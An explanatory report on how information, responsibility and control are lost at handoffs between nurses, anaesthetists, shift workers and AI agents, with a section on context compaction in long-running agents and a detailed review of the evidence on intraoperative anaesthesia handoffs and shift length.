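# Information loss at handoffs between shifts, teams and automated systems

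## What passes from one worker to the next

In a handoff, one worker or system (the sender) passes unfinished work, and responsibility for it, to another (the receiver). British hospitals call this a handover. Nurses and control-room operators do it at every change of shift. An automated car does it when it returns control to the driver, and AI systems that spend hours on one task now do it as well.

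For example, a day nurse on a medical ward is handing over a patient to a night nurse at seven in the evening. The patient is an elderly woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her last blood test showed her blood clotting much too slowly, so the day nurse left out the six o'clock dose. A second sample is at the laboratory. The doctor has said to give no more warfarin until he has seen the result, which should arrive at about nine.

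The night nurse needs information, such as what the test showed, what the doctor said and what is due at nine. At seven o'clock he also takes on responsibility for the patient's care, and if nobody looks up the test result after that, the failure is his. Finally, he takes control, which is the power to act on the work. On a ward, this can be as simple as holding the keys to the drug cupboard.

Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011), in *The Importance of the Verbal Shift Handover Report*, describe a handover as the passing and acceptance of responsibility for a patient's care, together with the sharing of relevant information. Because the receiver must accept responsibility, the sender cannot complete a handoff alone. *Am I getting an accurate picture*, an article on assessing handovers in remote settings, defines a handover as the transfer of information along with control over the patient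 or responsibility for the patient. The "or" is right because information, control and responsibility can pass separately, although they usually pass together in a few minutes of talk.

### When one passes without the others

Randell and colleagues watched 48 shift handoffs on three English hospital wards in 2007, and their field notes include some in which information passed but responsibility did not clearly pass with it. In one, a junior doctor told a more senior doctor coming on duty about a baby with a bloated abdomen, and added, "I'm just letting you know in case they phone you." The senior doctor now knew about the baby but apparently had nothing to do about her. In another, a doctor starting a night shift was told to chase blood results for a liver patient. She knew the patient from the night before but still objected, because she thought the day staff should have given the job to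 the liver specialists.

Responsibility can also pass without information. On the general medical ward, the day doctors went off duty at five and an on-call team covered the patients. The hospital's managers expected the two teams to talk, but the researchers saw no such conversation in ten days on the ward. As far as they could tell, responsibility passed at five o'clock without any exchange of information. Under AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the sender must know that the receiver is aware of assuming responsibility.

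A worker can also take control before understanding the situation. In 1988, the night shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Similarly, a driver who answers a takeover request, an automated car's signal to resume control, may take the wheel before working out what is wrong. In other cases, the incoming worker has the information and the responsibility but not the means to act. If the day nurse takes the drug keys home, the night nurse cannot open the drug cupboard, even with a complete briefing and full charge of the shift.

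### Facts, reasons, constraints and open tasks

Information is itself a mixture, and its parts do not get lost in the same way.

Facts are the easiest to recover. If the day nurse forgets to mention the clotting result, the night nurse can look at the chart or ring the laboratory. The risk is in mistaking a report that something was done for evidence that it worked. "I sent the sample" does not establish that the lab has it. Similarly, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on AI that operates a computer through its screen, treats a command to export a file and the sight of the saved file as different evidence about progress.

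Reasons are harder to pass on than facts. A blank on the drug chart at six o'clock could mean that the nurse withheld the dose on purpose or forgot it. A receiver who guesses wrong may give the missing dose. On one of the wards that Randell and colleagues observed, the outgoing nurse avoided this by saying that the patient had missed his warfarin and giving the reason, an INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) of 5.2. Programmers have the same trouble with inherited files. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), a study of AI systems that take over half-finished programming jobs, points out that a successor with only the files cannot tell why a file changed, what the predecessor tested or what failed.

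A constraint is a condition that limits how the work may be done and stays in force until someone with authority lifts it, such as "No warfarin until the doctor has seen the result." *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example in which a user asks an AI assistant to email Sarah that the user will be late and, from now on, to show the draft before sending anything. Without the second instruction, the goal would be the same, but the assistant could send the email without showing the draft. The instruction also applies to later emails, until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends.

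*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a constraint of this kind into four parts: the stop itself, the condition that would end it, the person who can settle that condition, and what the receiver may do in the meantime. On the ward, these are the ban on warfarin, the doctor seeing the result, the doctor, and watching the patient for bleeding. Separating the parts makes it easier to notice when a true message leaves one out. If the day nurse says, "The doctor wants to have a look at the clotting result," that is true but omits the ban on warfarin. The paper distinguishes information that is still available from information that still directs action, and its example is a message that mentions a missing security approval but calls it a formality.

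Constraints on behaviour are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) contrasts them with constraints on the product, which a receiver can often infer from the product itself. For example, a blue header on a half-built web page is decent evidence that somebody wanted one, but the page's files wouldn't show that the customer had also said to leave the payment system alone.

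Workers also hand over open tasks, such as looking up a result at nine or ringing the doctor. Pending test results are a common concern, and *When teamwork is not enough*, a paper on hospital handoffs, lists them among the things that can delay treatment when staff do not communicate them clearly. An open task may also be someone else's to do. The nurses whom Randell and colleagues observed told the next nurse which reviews a dietician or speech therapist still had to do, so that the next nurse could make sure they happened.

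Designers of AI systems sort information in much the same way. One template in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) has headings for the task, the rules, the work done so far, findings, approvals and next steps, but none for reasons. Under approvals, the model must give the exact answer it received, which is a sensible precaution because an approval lifts a constraint.

All of this can reach the receiver through a record or a note. A record is the full trace of what the workers saw and did, such as a log, a chart or an agent's complete history. A note is a short account that someone writes for the receiver in place of the record. (Hospital staff often call the patient's chart "the notes", although it is a record.) In another exchange that Randell and colleagues describe, an outgoing nurse said that a patient was due for a repeat heart scan. The oncoming nurse disagreed, and they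 checked the chart, where a doctor had written that the patient did not need the scan.

A record can settle a dispute only if somebody wrote the answer down. Nurses say things at handoffs that are never written down. In the AI experiments in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), the "full" record contains the screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning. Someone who checks a record to learn why something was done may therefore not find the reason there.

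### Whether the receiver can still ask

The heart-scan exchange ended well because both nurses were there in person. How much a receiver can question the sender depends a good deal on the form of the handoff.

At a shift change, the sender and receiver usually do the same job in the same place, and their shifts overlap. The receiver can ask anything during the overlap, but afterwards has to telephone the sender, who may be asleep. According to *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*, these handoffs emphasize important data and outstanding tasks, while handing off a newly assessed patient requires more description, interpretation and planning from the sender.

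A transfer between departments involves people who do different work. *Assessing Postoperative Handover Quality Among Nurses Across Surgical and Recovery Units* deals with a common one, the move from the operating theatre to the recovery unit, where the patient is still unstable. The recovery nurse can question the surgical team, who are still in the building but may already be operating on the next patient. The nurse may also not know what to ask, because they were not in the theatre.

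When automation hands control to a person, that person can read the display but can't ask follow-up questions through ordinary warning lights or cockpit alarms. In a moving car, there would also be little time for an answer.

### AI agents, context windows and compaction

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor, a browser or email. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent more briefly as a language model autonomously using tools in a loop. The model produces a command, a program around it runs the command and returns the output as text, and the model produces the next command.

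All that text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the text on which the company trained the model. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, which would be about 2,500 pages at the same rate. An agent that spends a day opening files and running tests can fill that window, because every file and every test result goes into it.

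Something then has to give. The usual answer is compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary. Wang and colleagues write the step as a formula. Let *H* be the history so far, ℓ(*H*) its length in tokens, *L* the limit of the window and α a fraction that the developer chooses. Once

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*,

a compactor *C*, typically a language model with instructions to summarise, turns *H* into a much shorter text *C*(*H*), and the agent continues from *C*(*H*) in place of *H*. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, this happens at roughly 100,000 tokens. Developers differ over what else to keep. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the model resumes with the original task, the new summary and the single latest step. The previous summary and all the older steps are gone from its window.

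The instruction in *RECAP* is to write "a handoff summary for another agent", even though the same model carries on with the task. The wording makes sense because a language model keeps its general knowledge and skill from training but has the history of the task only as text in its context window. Once that text is gone, the model remembers no more of the task than a different agent with the same training would, whereas a person who reads her own note the next morning still remembers something of the day before. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* similarly compares separate sessions of work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

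A later Anthropic post on coding agents uses "handoff" more narrowly than Liu does. It separates compaction, where the same agent continues with a shortened history, from a context reset, where a new agent starts with an empty context window and a structured handoff. The distinction is useful to engineers because some models rushed to finish as their windows filled and needed a reset. It matters less for information loss, because in both cases the receiver works from a summary of the record the sender had. This report therefore follows Liu in counting both as handoffs.

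Somebody has to give a new agent access to the files or the mailbox, but a model keeps all its access after compaction, and only its context changes. If the summary omits the user's instruction to delete nothing, the model can still delete files and emails.

An agent that continues from a compacted summary also has no one to ask about what was left out. The compaction prompt in *FOCUS* (2026), another method for agents on long tasks, tells the model that it is writing to its future self and that "anything you leave out is gone for good". Summaries in *NorthCUA Technical Report* include references to their sources, so the agent can at least look things up. Two separate agents can exchange questions if they run at the same time and a developer has built a channel for it. In the takeovers that KC and Budathoki arranged, the predecessor finished its notes before the successor began.

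An agent that takes over work from a person can stop and ask her questions, if its developers allow this and she is available. When the agent hands the work back, she can question it in turn and will get fluent replies. But if compaction has happened in between, the agent bases those replies on the note that compaction left and whatever it can still look up. She may not be able to read the note herself. OpenAI tells developers that the compacted item its service returns is encrypted and not meant for people to interpret.

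Handoffs raise several practical questions, listed here roughly in the order a sender and a receiver meet them. Should the work change hands at all, or would a longer shift do less harm? What should the sender say, and how can either of them tell whether the receiver has understood it? What must be written down when the two shifts never meet? Who is responsible, from what moment, and does that person know it? How long does a driver or a pilot need to take back control safely? What information is lost when one AI agent takes over from another, does the summary keep the limits a user set, and what can a person still check when the work returns? How can anyone test a handoff before something goes wrong? Much of the older evidence comes from nurses, doctors, operators and pilots, so how much of it applies to an agent that remembers nothing outside its context window?

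## Deciding whether to hand over at all

The day nurse on the medical ward goes home at seven because the rota ends her shift then. Twelve-hour shifts give two handoffs a day and eight-hour shifts give three, so the manager who drew up the rota had already chosen how often her patients would change hands. Fewer handoffs mean fewer chances to lose the reason for a missing dose of warfarin. They also mean longer hours for each nurse, and tired people make mistakes of their own. A change of staff has another possible benefit, which is that the newcomer may notice something the first person missed. (A developer who switches AI models in mid-task faces a similar choice.)

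The best test of this trade-off comes from anaesthesia during surgery. An anaesthetist keeps a patient unconscious and stable, often for hours, by adjusting drugs, fluids and breathing. Researchers call it a complete handoff when a colleague takes over and the first anaesthetist does not come back. Reported handoff rates depend on the hospital and on what researchers count. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety*, an article on scheduling anaesthetists, gives a range of 2% to 40% of operations.

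Several of the largest cohort studies, which compare patients whose anaesthetist happened to hand over with patients whose anaesthetist stayed, point to harm from handoffs. The one randomised trial, which assigned patients to a handoff by chance, found no harm.

### Why long operations make handoffs look dangerous

The largest cohort comes from Ontario, where Philip Jones and colleagues examined the health records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. They found a complete handoff in 5,941 cases, or 1.9%. IHPI (2018), a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan, reported that 44% of the patients with a handoff died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the other patients.

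The two groups had very different operations, though. The median operation lasted 275 minutes with a handoff and 180 minutes without one. Operations with a handoff were also more often urgent (42% against 27%) or on the brain. A long operation is more likely to run past the end of someone's shift, and it is also more dangerous, partly because difficult operations take longer. In heart bypass surgery, for example, *Impact of Operating Room Efficiencies on Patient Outcomes* found 9% higher odds of death for every additional 15 minutes.

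Comparing complication rates between operations with and without a handoff can make harmless handoffs look harmful. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 short operations, of which 20% lead to complications, and 1,000 long ones, of which 40% do. Anaesthetists hand over in 5% of the short operations and 25% of the long ones, and the handoffs do no harm. The handoff group then consists of 50 short operations and 250 long ones, with 10 + 100 = 110 complications among 300 patients, or 37%. The other group has 190 + 300 = 490 complications among 1,700 patients, or 29%. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the length of the operation, makes both the handoff and the complication more likely.

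Jones and colleagues tried to remove the differences between patients who had a handoff and those who didn't by weighting. They first estimated each patient's probability of having a handoff from age, illnesses, the type, length and urgency of the operation, and a few other factors. They then weighted each patient by one divided by the estimated probability of what happened to that patient, whether a handoff or no handoff. A patient who had a handoff despite a 2% chance of one counts fifty times, while a patient who had one with a 20% chance counts five times. This gives more weight to the rare short and simple operations with a handoff, so that the two groups become similar on every factor in the calculation.

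After weighting, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 6.8, or about one more bad outcome for every 15 complete handoffs. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 4.5 to 9.1. The death rate alone was 1.2 points higher.

So the kind of operation accounted for about half of the raw difference. The handoff may have caused the other half, but so may factors missing from the Ontario records. Jones and colleagues identified handoffs from the replacement anaesthetist's bill, which reliably shows that a handoff took place but not the hour or the reason. If some anaesthetists called for a replacement because an operation was going badly, the handoff group would have worse outcomes however good the briefing was.

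A smaller study shows how much the choice of adjustments matters. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, analysed 12,111 operations at two Emory University hospitals and added the adjustments in stages. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of a complication with a handoff divided by the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. For complete handoffs, the ratio started at 1.89. Adjusting for the patient's age, sex and general health lowered it only slightly, to 1.76. Adjusting also for the length and complexity of the operation and for evening or weekend starts lowered it to 1.12, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.31.

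That does not rule out harm from handoffs, because the interval includes an increase of nearly a third in the odds. A handoff might also slow an operation down while the newcomer catches up, and adjusting for the operation's length would hide any harm caused by that delay.

Other cohorts don't settle the matter either. At the Cleveland Clinic, the rate of death or serious complications rose from 8.8% with no handoff to 21.2% with four or more. After adjusting for length, diagnosis, procedure and other differences, Saager and colleagues found 8% higher odds for each handoff. *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Terekhov and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method on 140,754 anaesthetics in Tennessee and found 4% lower odds for each handoff, with an interval that included no effect. *Association between paediatric intraoperative anaesthesia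 handover and adverse postoperative outcomes* (Kannampallil, Lew and Pfeifer, 2021) found no association in children's surgery.

The most worrying figures come from heart surgery. Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, studied 102,156 patients in Ontario. The risk of death within 30 days was 89% higher after a complete handoff in a weighted analysis, and 50% higher in an ordinary regression on the same patients. Both results point to harm, but they differ too much to give a reliable estimate of its size.

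### What happened when chance decided

Randomisation avoids most of this trouble because it tends to balance the groups even on things nobody recorded. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) ran the HandiCAP trial at 12 German centres between 2019 and 2021 and reported it in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*. Eligible patients had a serious illness (class 3 or 4 on the scale anaesthetists use for general health) and were due for major inpatient surgery of at least two hours. A central system assigned 908 of them to a complete handoff and 909 to none. In the handoff group, the first handoff typically came 144 minutes after the start of anaesthesia.

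The combined outcome, defined much as in Ontario, was death, return to hospital or a serious complication within 30 days. It occurred in 30% of the handoff group and 33% of the other group. The difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handing over, but the interval ran from 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse, so chance could easily account for it. Serious complications occurred in 22% of each group. Slightly fewer patients died after a handoff (2.1% against 3.4%), but chance could account for that too.

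An increase of one point would fit the trial's data, so the trial does not prove that handoffs are harmless. But it conflicts with the Ontario estimate, because its interval allows an increase of at most 1.9 points and the Ontario interval starts at 4.5. If both teams had measured the effect of the same kind of handoff, at least one of them would very probably be wrong.

Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led the German trial, said in a talk for Rethinking Clinical Trials that it included no operations at night or at weekends, when there are fewer staff and they are more tired. German hospitals also have a supervising anaesthetist who covers three or four operating theatres, in addition to the anaesthetist in each room, whereas in Ontario one doctor normally looks after one patient. A supervisor who already knows the case could catch some of what the anaesthetist in the room forgets to pass on, although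 the trial did not test this.

The centres had no standard protocol for handoffs, such as the I-PASS checklist some hospitals use, but Meersch-Dini said her team told the anaesthetists what information to pass on and let them do it in their usual way. The handoffs may therefore have been a little better than ordinary ones. Staff also knew which group each patient was in, and anaesthetists may take more care over handoffs when they know they are being studied.

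For planned daytime surgery, the trial is still much better evidence than the cohorts. An anaesthetist who has been in theatre for two and a half hours on a weekday is probably not exhausted, so relief from fatigue had little chance to make up for any lost information, yet the patients did no worse.

### Why pooling the studies did not settle it

Researchers often combine conflicting studies in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of their results. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, using 13 cohorts and HandiCAP, which together included more than a million patients. Eight of the 14 studies reported a combined measure of death and complications. For these eight, Zou and colleagues calculated an adjusted relative risk of 1.44 (interval 1.23 to 1.69), which would mean 44% more of these outcomes with a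 handoff.

Averaging the studies partly cancels out their random errors, but it doesn't remove confounding, which biases most of these cohorts in the same direction. If long operations inflate the result in each cohort, adding more patients only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated number. HandiCAP supplied 1,772 of the patients, about one in 600, and is the only study in which the length of the operation could not influence who got the handoff. Zou and colleagues found that the result held up when they left out one study at a time, which suggests that no single study is responsible for it, but this check can't detect a bias that nearly all the studies share.

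The studies also disagree too much for an average to be very useful. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between results that is beyond what chance would produce, was 97.6%. Evidently, handoffs had different effects in different places, the researchers measured those effects differently, or both.

The 1.44 also has a simpler problem. These are the adjusted results of the eight studies. They are only roughly comparable, because most are odds ratios and a few are for each additional handoff.

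| Study population | Patients or operations | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel surgery, United States | 927 | 1.44 (1.09–1.91) |
| Major surgery, Ontario | 313,066 | 1.23 (1.16–1.32) |
| Inpatient surgery, Emory University | 12,111 | 1.12 (0.96–1.31) |
| Non-cardiac surgery, United States | 121,077 | 1.09 (1.05–1.12) |
| Non-cardiac surgery, Cleveland Clinic | 135,810 | 1.08 (1.05–1.10) |
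| Inpatient surgery, Tennessee | 140,754 | 0.96 (0.90–1.02) |
| Children's surgery, United States | 78,321 | 0.92 (0.75–1.13) |
| Major surgery, Germany (randomised) | 1,772 | 0.89 (0.72–1.10) |

No average of these numbers can come to 1.44, because seven of the eight are lower. Their plain average is about 1.1. The raw rates, however, give a ratio of 1.48 for Ontario and 1.47 for a change of senior anaesthetist at Emory. Zou and colleagues probably pooled unadjusted rates, in which case their headline figure includes all the confounding that the original researchers had tried to remove.

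Zou and colleagues' tables contain other errors, so the original papers are worth checking. The tables list both Ontario studies as single-centre, although each covers the whole province. They also report HandiCAP's ratio of 0.89 as the ratio for deaths, but it is for the combined outcome. The ratio for deaths alone was 0.61. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish cause and effect.

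### Fresh eyes

Handoffs surely lose information sometimes, yet the German patients did not suffer for it, possibly because a handoff also catches errors. James Bagian and Douglas Paull made this case in an editorial on the Ontario study, quoted by IHPI, writing that the handoff "could almost be considered an embedded independent consult" and that the receiver brings "fresh eyes". A colleague who walks in and sees a patient's current blood pressure may be less willing to accept it than an anaesthetist who has watched it drift down over three hours and got used to it.

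The evidence on changes of anaesthetist began in the 1970s, when Cooper and colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthetists at a city teaching hospital about preventable incidents that had harmed a patient or could have done. They collected 359 incidents, and human error played a part in 82%. When the team started on a second hospital, most of the patterns were similar, with one striking difference, which was that changes of anaesthetist there had caused as many incidents as they had uncovered or corrected. The researchers thought such changes could still be good practice if the anaesthetists took care to pass on both information and authority.

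Cooper's team returned to the subject in 1982. According to Sun and colleagues, the relieving anaesthetist discovered an error, or the cause of one, in 29% of the incidents that involved relief. A newcomer can therefore catch errors, but interviews cannot show how often, because people remember some incidents and forget others, and nobody counted the handoffs in which nothing happened. An error that a newcomer finds is also more memorable than a fact that is lost without anyone noticing.

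Short breaks are a useful comparison, since the first anaesthetist comes back after a few minutes and still knows the case. Zou and colleagues report that in the Tennessee data, operations with breaks had 7% lower odds of death or serious complications (interval 2% to 11% lower). Perhaps the rest helped, or the second person spotted something. But anaesthetists are unlikely to take a break while a patient is bleeding, so breaks may be more common in operations that are going well, and this time the confounding would make leaving look safer than it is.

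Information is also lost when staff hand over for a break. Nurse anaesthetists in *Understanding the perceptions and experiences of Certified Registered Nurse Anaesthetists regarding handovers* said that colleagues cut the briefing short when they expected to be gone for only 15 minutes. One pointed out that "you don't know what's going to happen when you're in there."

### The price of carrying on

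A hospital that wants fewer handoffs has to keep people at work for longer. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) recounts how limits on junior doctors' shifts changed in the United States. The body that accredits their training limited shifts to 24 hours in 2003, with up to six more for certain duties. In 2011 it introduced a 16-hour limit, then withdrew it after evidence of more handoffs and broken continuity.

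In one trial from their review, Desai and colleagues randomly assigned junior doctors in internal medicine to schedules that followed either the 2003 rules or the 2011 rules, which required shorter shifts. Doctors on the shorter shifts slept more when they were on call, but they handed over more often, spent less of the daytime on the ward and had less time for teaching. The perceived quality of care was also lower.

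For patients, the harm from longer shifts and the harm from more handoffs seem to be about equal. When Daitch and colleagues pooled the randomised trials that had counted deaths, the ratio for death with shorter shifts was 1.02, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.05. In the wider set of studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, most of them observational, the odds of death were 16% lower. As in anaesthesia, studies without randomisation found a large difference that did not appear in the trials, but here the difference favoured the schedule with more handoffs.

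Counting deaths can miss other harms to patients, but two randomised trials in intensive care suggested that doctors made fewer serious errors on shorter shifts. Shift length may also affect doctors' own safety. One study of first-year doctors under the 2011 rules found 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments.

In a survey cited by *Work-related fatigue in anesthesia and intensive care medicine*, a German review, 44% of anaesthetists said they had made errors because of fatigue, and 3% said such an error had harmed a patient at least once. The review also puts the risk of an incident 1.44 times higher during night work.

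This is harder to see in patient outcomes. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.65 million American operations that compared the same anaesthetists at different points in their working time. Death or a major complication followed 12.1% of operations that began after at least 16 hours of continuous work, against 12.0% of the others. Deaths alone were 1.3% against 1.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. With a 12-hour threshold the combined outcome was clearly worse, by 1.1 percentage points, and with a 20-hour threshold there was no difference. Tiredness should increase with time, so either something else about late operations is involved or there are too few data on the longest shifts. These anaesthetists were also starting new cases, so bringing in somebody else at that point would not have required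 a handoff in the middle of an operation.

### When to hand over and when to carry on

On this evidence, whether to hand over should depend on the case, and most obviously on whether the receiver is fresher than the sender, because a handoff from one tired person to another risks losing information for very little gain. Sun and colleagues found higher mortality after handoffs only in heart operations that began during normal working hours. Louise Sun suggested a reason to Reuters Health, in *Anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality*. A long operation that starts in the morning passes in the evening to a colleague who may have worked all day, whereas one that starts at night passes in the morning to someone who has slept. This is only her guess, and she added that the daytime cases that last into the evening are the long, complicated ones, so confounding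 may explain some of the pattern.

The timing of a handoff matters as well. The nurse anaesthetists thought handoffs were riskier just after the patient is anaesthetised, when tasks such as giving antibiotics may be half done, and again close to waking. In Sun and colleagues' study, the increase in deaths was larger for handoffs during or after the use of the heart-lung machine than for earlier ones. This is weak support for the nurses' view, because the researchers had to estimate the timing and the confidence intervals for the two increases overlap. An anaesthetist who is due to leave at 6:00 can hand over at 5:40 if the patient is stable and the surgeon is about to begin something difficult.

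The decision also depends on how much work remains. The receiver has to learn the case whether the operation has twenty minutes to go or four hours, but a rested person is useful for as long as the work lasts. With twenty minutes left, a sender who is still alert should normally finish. Complicated cases take longer to explain, which favors finishing, but they also last longer, which favors handing over. The harm in Sun's data was greater in complex operations, and a sender who expects to leave during one would do better to have the colleague come in early and watch for a while.

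Fatigue can override all of this. Someone who has worked through the night and is struggling to concentrate should hand over to a rested colleague, if one is available, rather than work three more hours to spare the patient a handoff. If nobody fresher can take over, a short break may be the best the hospital can offer, and whoever covers it should get a proper briefing even if the break lasts only fifteen minutes.

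## Briefing the receiver and checking what was understood

The day nurse has several patients to hand over before she leaves, and a few minutes for each. With the woman on warfarin, she might start by saying that this patient needs watching. She would then explain the missing six o'clock dose and tell the night nurse that the doctor has ruled out more warfarin and that the result is due at nine. She would also tell him to ring the doctor straight away if the patient starts bleeding before then. He would ask which doctor is on call and repeat the plan in his own words, and the day nurse would correct anything he got wrong.

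In about a minute, the sender has chosen what matters, said it, given the reason and warned of what could go wrong. The receiver has asked a question and given a read-back, restating the information so that the sender can correct any mistakes. Doctors without handoff training tend to skip several of these steps, especially the read-back.

### Choosing what to say

Someone who has spent twelve hours with a patient can't pass on everything she knows in a minute, so she has to choose what to say. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, looked at how well doctors make this choice. In a simulation, 30 hospital doctors in Geneva took over four patients for the night, dealt with a nurse's calls about two of them and about two new patients, and then briefed a colleague on all six. Three senior doctors had agreed on what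 each briefing should contain. On average, the participants passed on 52% of it, and only 37% of what they told the colleague was on the seniors' list.

The supervisors in the group had worked for an average of 6.5 years longer than the residents (doctors in specialist training) but scored slightly lower, perhaps because experienced doctors leave more unsaid. Three other senior doctors would probably have drawn up a somewhat different list, so the 52% is only a rough figure. But whichever list is used, a briefing that is nearly two-thirds padding is a problem because the receiver has to pick out the important third while listening.

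The order of information made this harder. Of the briefings, 97% began with the patient's history, and about half ended with how ill the patient was. A receiver who is told at the start that a patient may get worse can listen to the history with that in mind, rather than having to think back over details he may not have taken in.

### Why senders think they have been understood

Even a well-chosen fact may not reach the receiver. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed interns (first-year doctors) in children's medicine at the University of Chicago after handoffs. They asked each outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient and why it mattered, then asked the incoming intern. Across 52 interviews and 72 patients, the most important item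 was not successfully communicated 60% of the time, although the sender believed it had been. The two interns also gave different reasons for 60% of the items, yet both rated the handoff highly.

The 60% may overstate how much the incoming interns missed. An intern could have heard that a child was allergic to penicillin but not ranked it among the most important points. A difference in ranking still matters, because a busy doctor will attend first to whatever she thinks is most important. The conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns talked in a room set aside for handoffs, with more experienced doctors supervising.

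Psychologists explain such failures with the idea of common ground, the knowledge that two people share and know that they share. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 account of conversation, the speaker and the listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. The listener contributes by nodding, saying "okay" or giving a reply that makes sense.

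However, a nod is weak evidence of understanding, because a tired receiver can nod at a sentence he has misunderstood. Speakers also tend to judge how clear they are by what they already know. "I held her six o'clock" sounds complete to the day nurse, who has been thinking about warfarin all afternoon, but the night nurse has just arrived, and the patient may also have an antibiotic due at six. Vineet Arora, one of the Chicago researchers, said in the Today's Hospitalist article *Problems with handoffs* that doctors "use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about." Her colleague Boaz Keysar, a psychologist, had thought people might take more care to be understood when a patient's health was at stake, but the interns misjudged their listeners as people do elsewhere.

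Phrasing a point as a task or a warning can help it get across. In the Chicago interviews, 65% of tasks and 69% of warnings about what to expect got across, but only 38% of plain facts did. So "look up the clotting result at nine and ring the doctor" is more likely to get across than "she's got a repeat INR pending". The comparison is not quite fair, because senders may have phrased their most important points as tasks, but the gap is large and rephrasing takes no extra effort.

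The sender still needs to give the reason for a task, because the instruction alone works only if things go to plan. For example, a night nurse told only to check a test result at nine may find nothing and move on if the laboratory has lost the sample. He will send another sample if he knows the doctor needs the result to decide about warfarin.

### Warnings, questions and read-back

A contingency plan tells the receiver what to do if something goes wrong. In Geneva, 54% of the briefings had none. For one of the eight simulated patients, only 16% of the doctors offered one. Senders probably skip this step because they expect a quiet night, and they are usually right. But when something does go wrong, the receiver needs the plan because the person who knows the patient best has gone home.

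Receivers usually ask questions. Every doctor in the Geneva simulation asked some when taking over the first four patients. But receivers can only ask about gaps they have noticed. The night nurse may ask when the blood test result is due, because the day nurse has mentioned the test. He is much less likely to ask whether he may give the next dose of warfarin if nobody has suggested that he shouldn't. Interruptions make this problem worse. In *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016), an emergency doctor said that nurses kept interrupting handoffs and "then things get missed".

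Read-back deals with misunderstandings that neither person has noticed. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch an error, and the armed forces and nuclear plants use the same method. It is rare in hospitals, except when a nurse takes an order by telephone. Only one of the 30 Geneva doctors summarised what she had heard, and she did so for one of her four patients.

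The best form of read-back depends on the message. A pilot repeats an altitude or a heading word for word because the exact number has to get across. A nurse who repeats "no warfarin until the doctor's seen the result" may have remembered the words without seeing what they mean for the ten o'clock drug round. If he says instead, "So I skip her warfarin tonight unless the doctor rings back and says otherwise," the day nurse can tell that he has understood. However it is worded, a read-back covers only what the sender said. If the day nurse forgot to mention that the warfarin was on hold, he can repeat her briefing perfectly and still give the dose.

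### Speech, notes and printed sheets

Receivers also forget some of what they are told, and the losses add up over several handoffs. Bhabra and colleagues (2007) passed information about 12 simulated patients through five successive handoffs. With speech alone, 2.5% of the information remained at the end. When the receivers took notes, 85.5% remained, and with a printed sheet, 99% did.

If each handoff keeps the same fraction *r* of the information it starts with, the fraction left after five handoffs is *r*⁵, so *r* is the fifth root of the final figure.

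| Method | Left after five handoffs | Implied share kept at each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 2.5% | 48% |
| Speech with note-taking | 85.5% | 97% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

Even small losses compound over repeated handoffs. A ward with twelve-hour shifts has 14 handoffs a week, and if each lost 3% of the remaining information, 65% of the original would be left after seven days. With eight-hour shifts and 21 handoffs, 53% would be left.

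The model assumes that each item is equally likely to survive, that the rate never changes and that lost items are never recovered. None of these assumptions is quite true on a ward. A nurse can recover a forgotten fact from the chart or the patient. Some items are also more memorable than others, so early handoffs probably lose more than the average and later ones less, because by then mostly the memorable items are left.

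The experiment was artificial at both extremes. Few doctors would try to hand over 12 patients without writing anything down, so the 2.5% mainly measures human memory. The 99% is partly due to the use of a complete sheet, which stays complete through five handovers even if nobody reads it.

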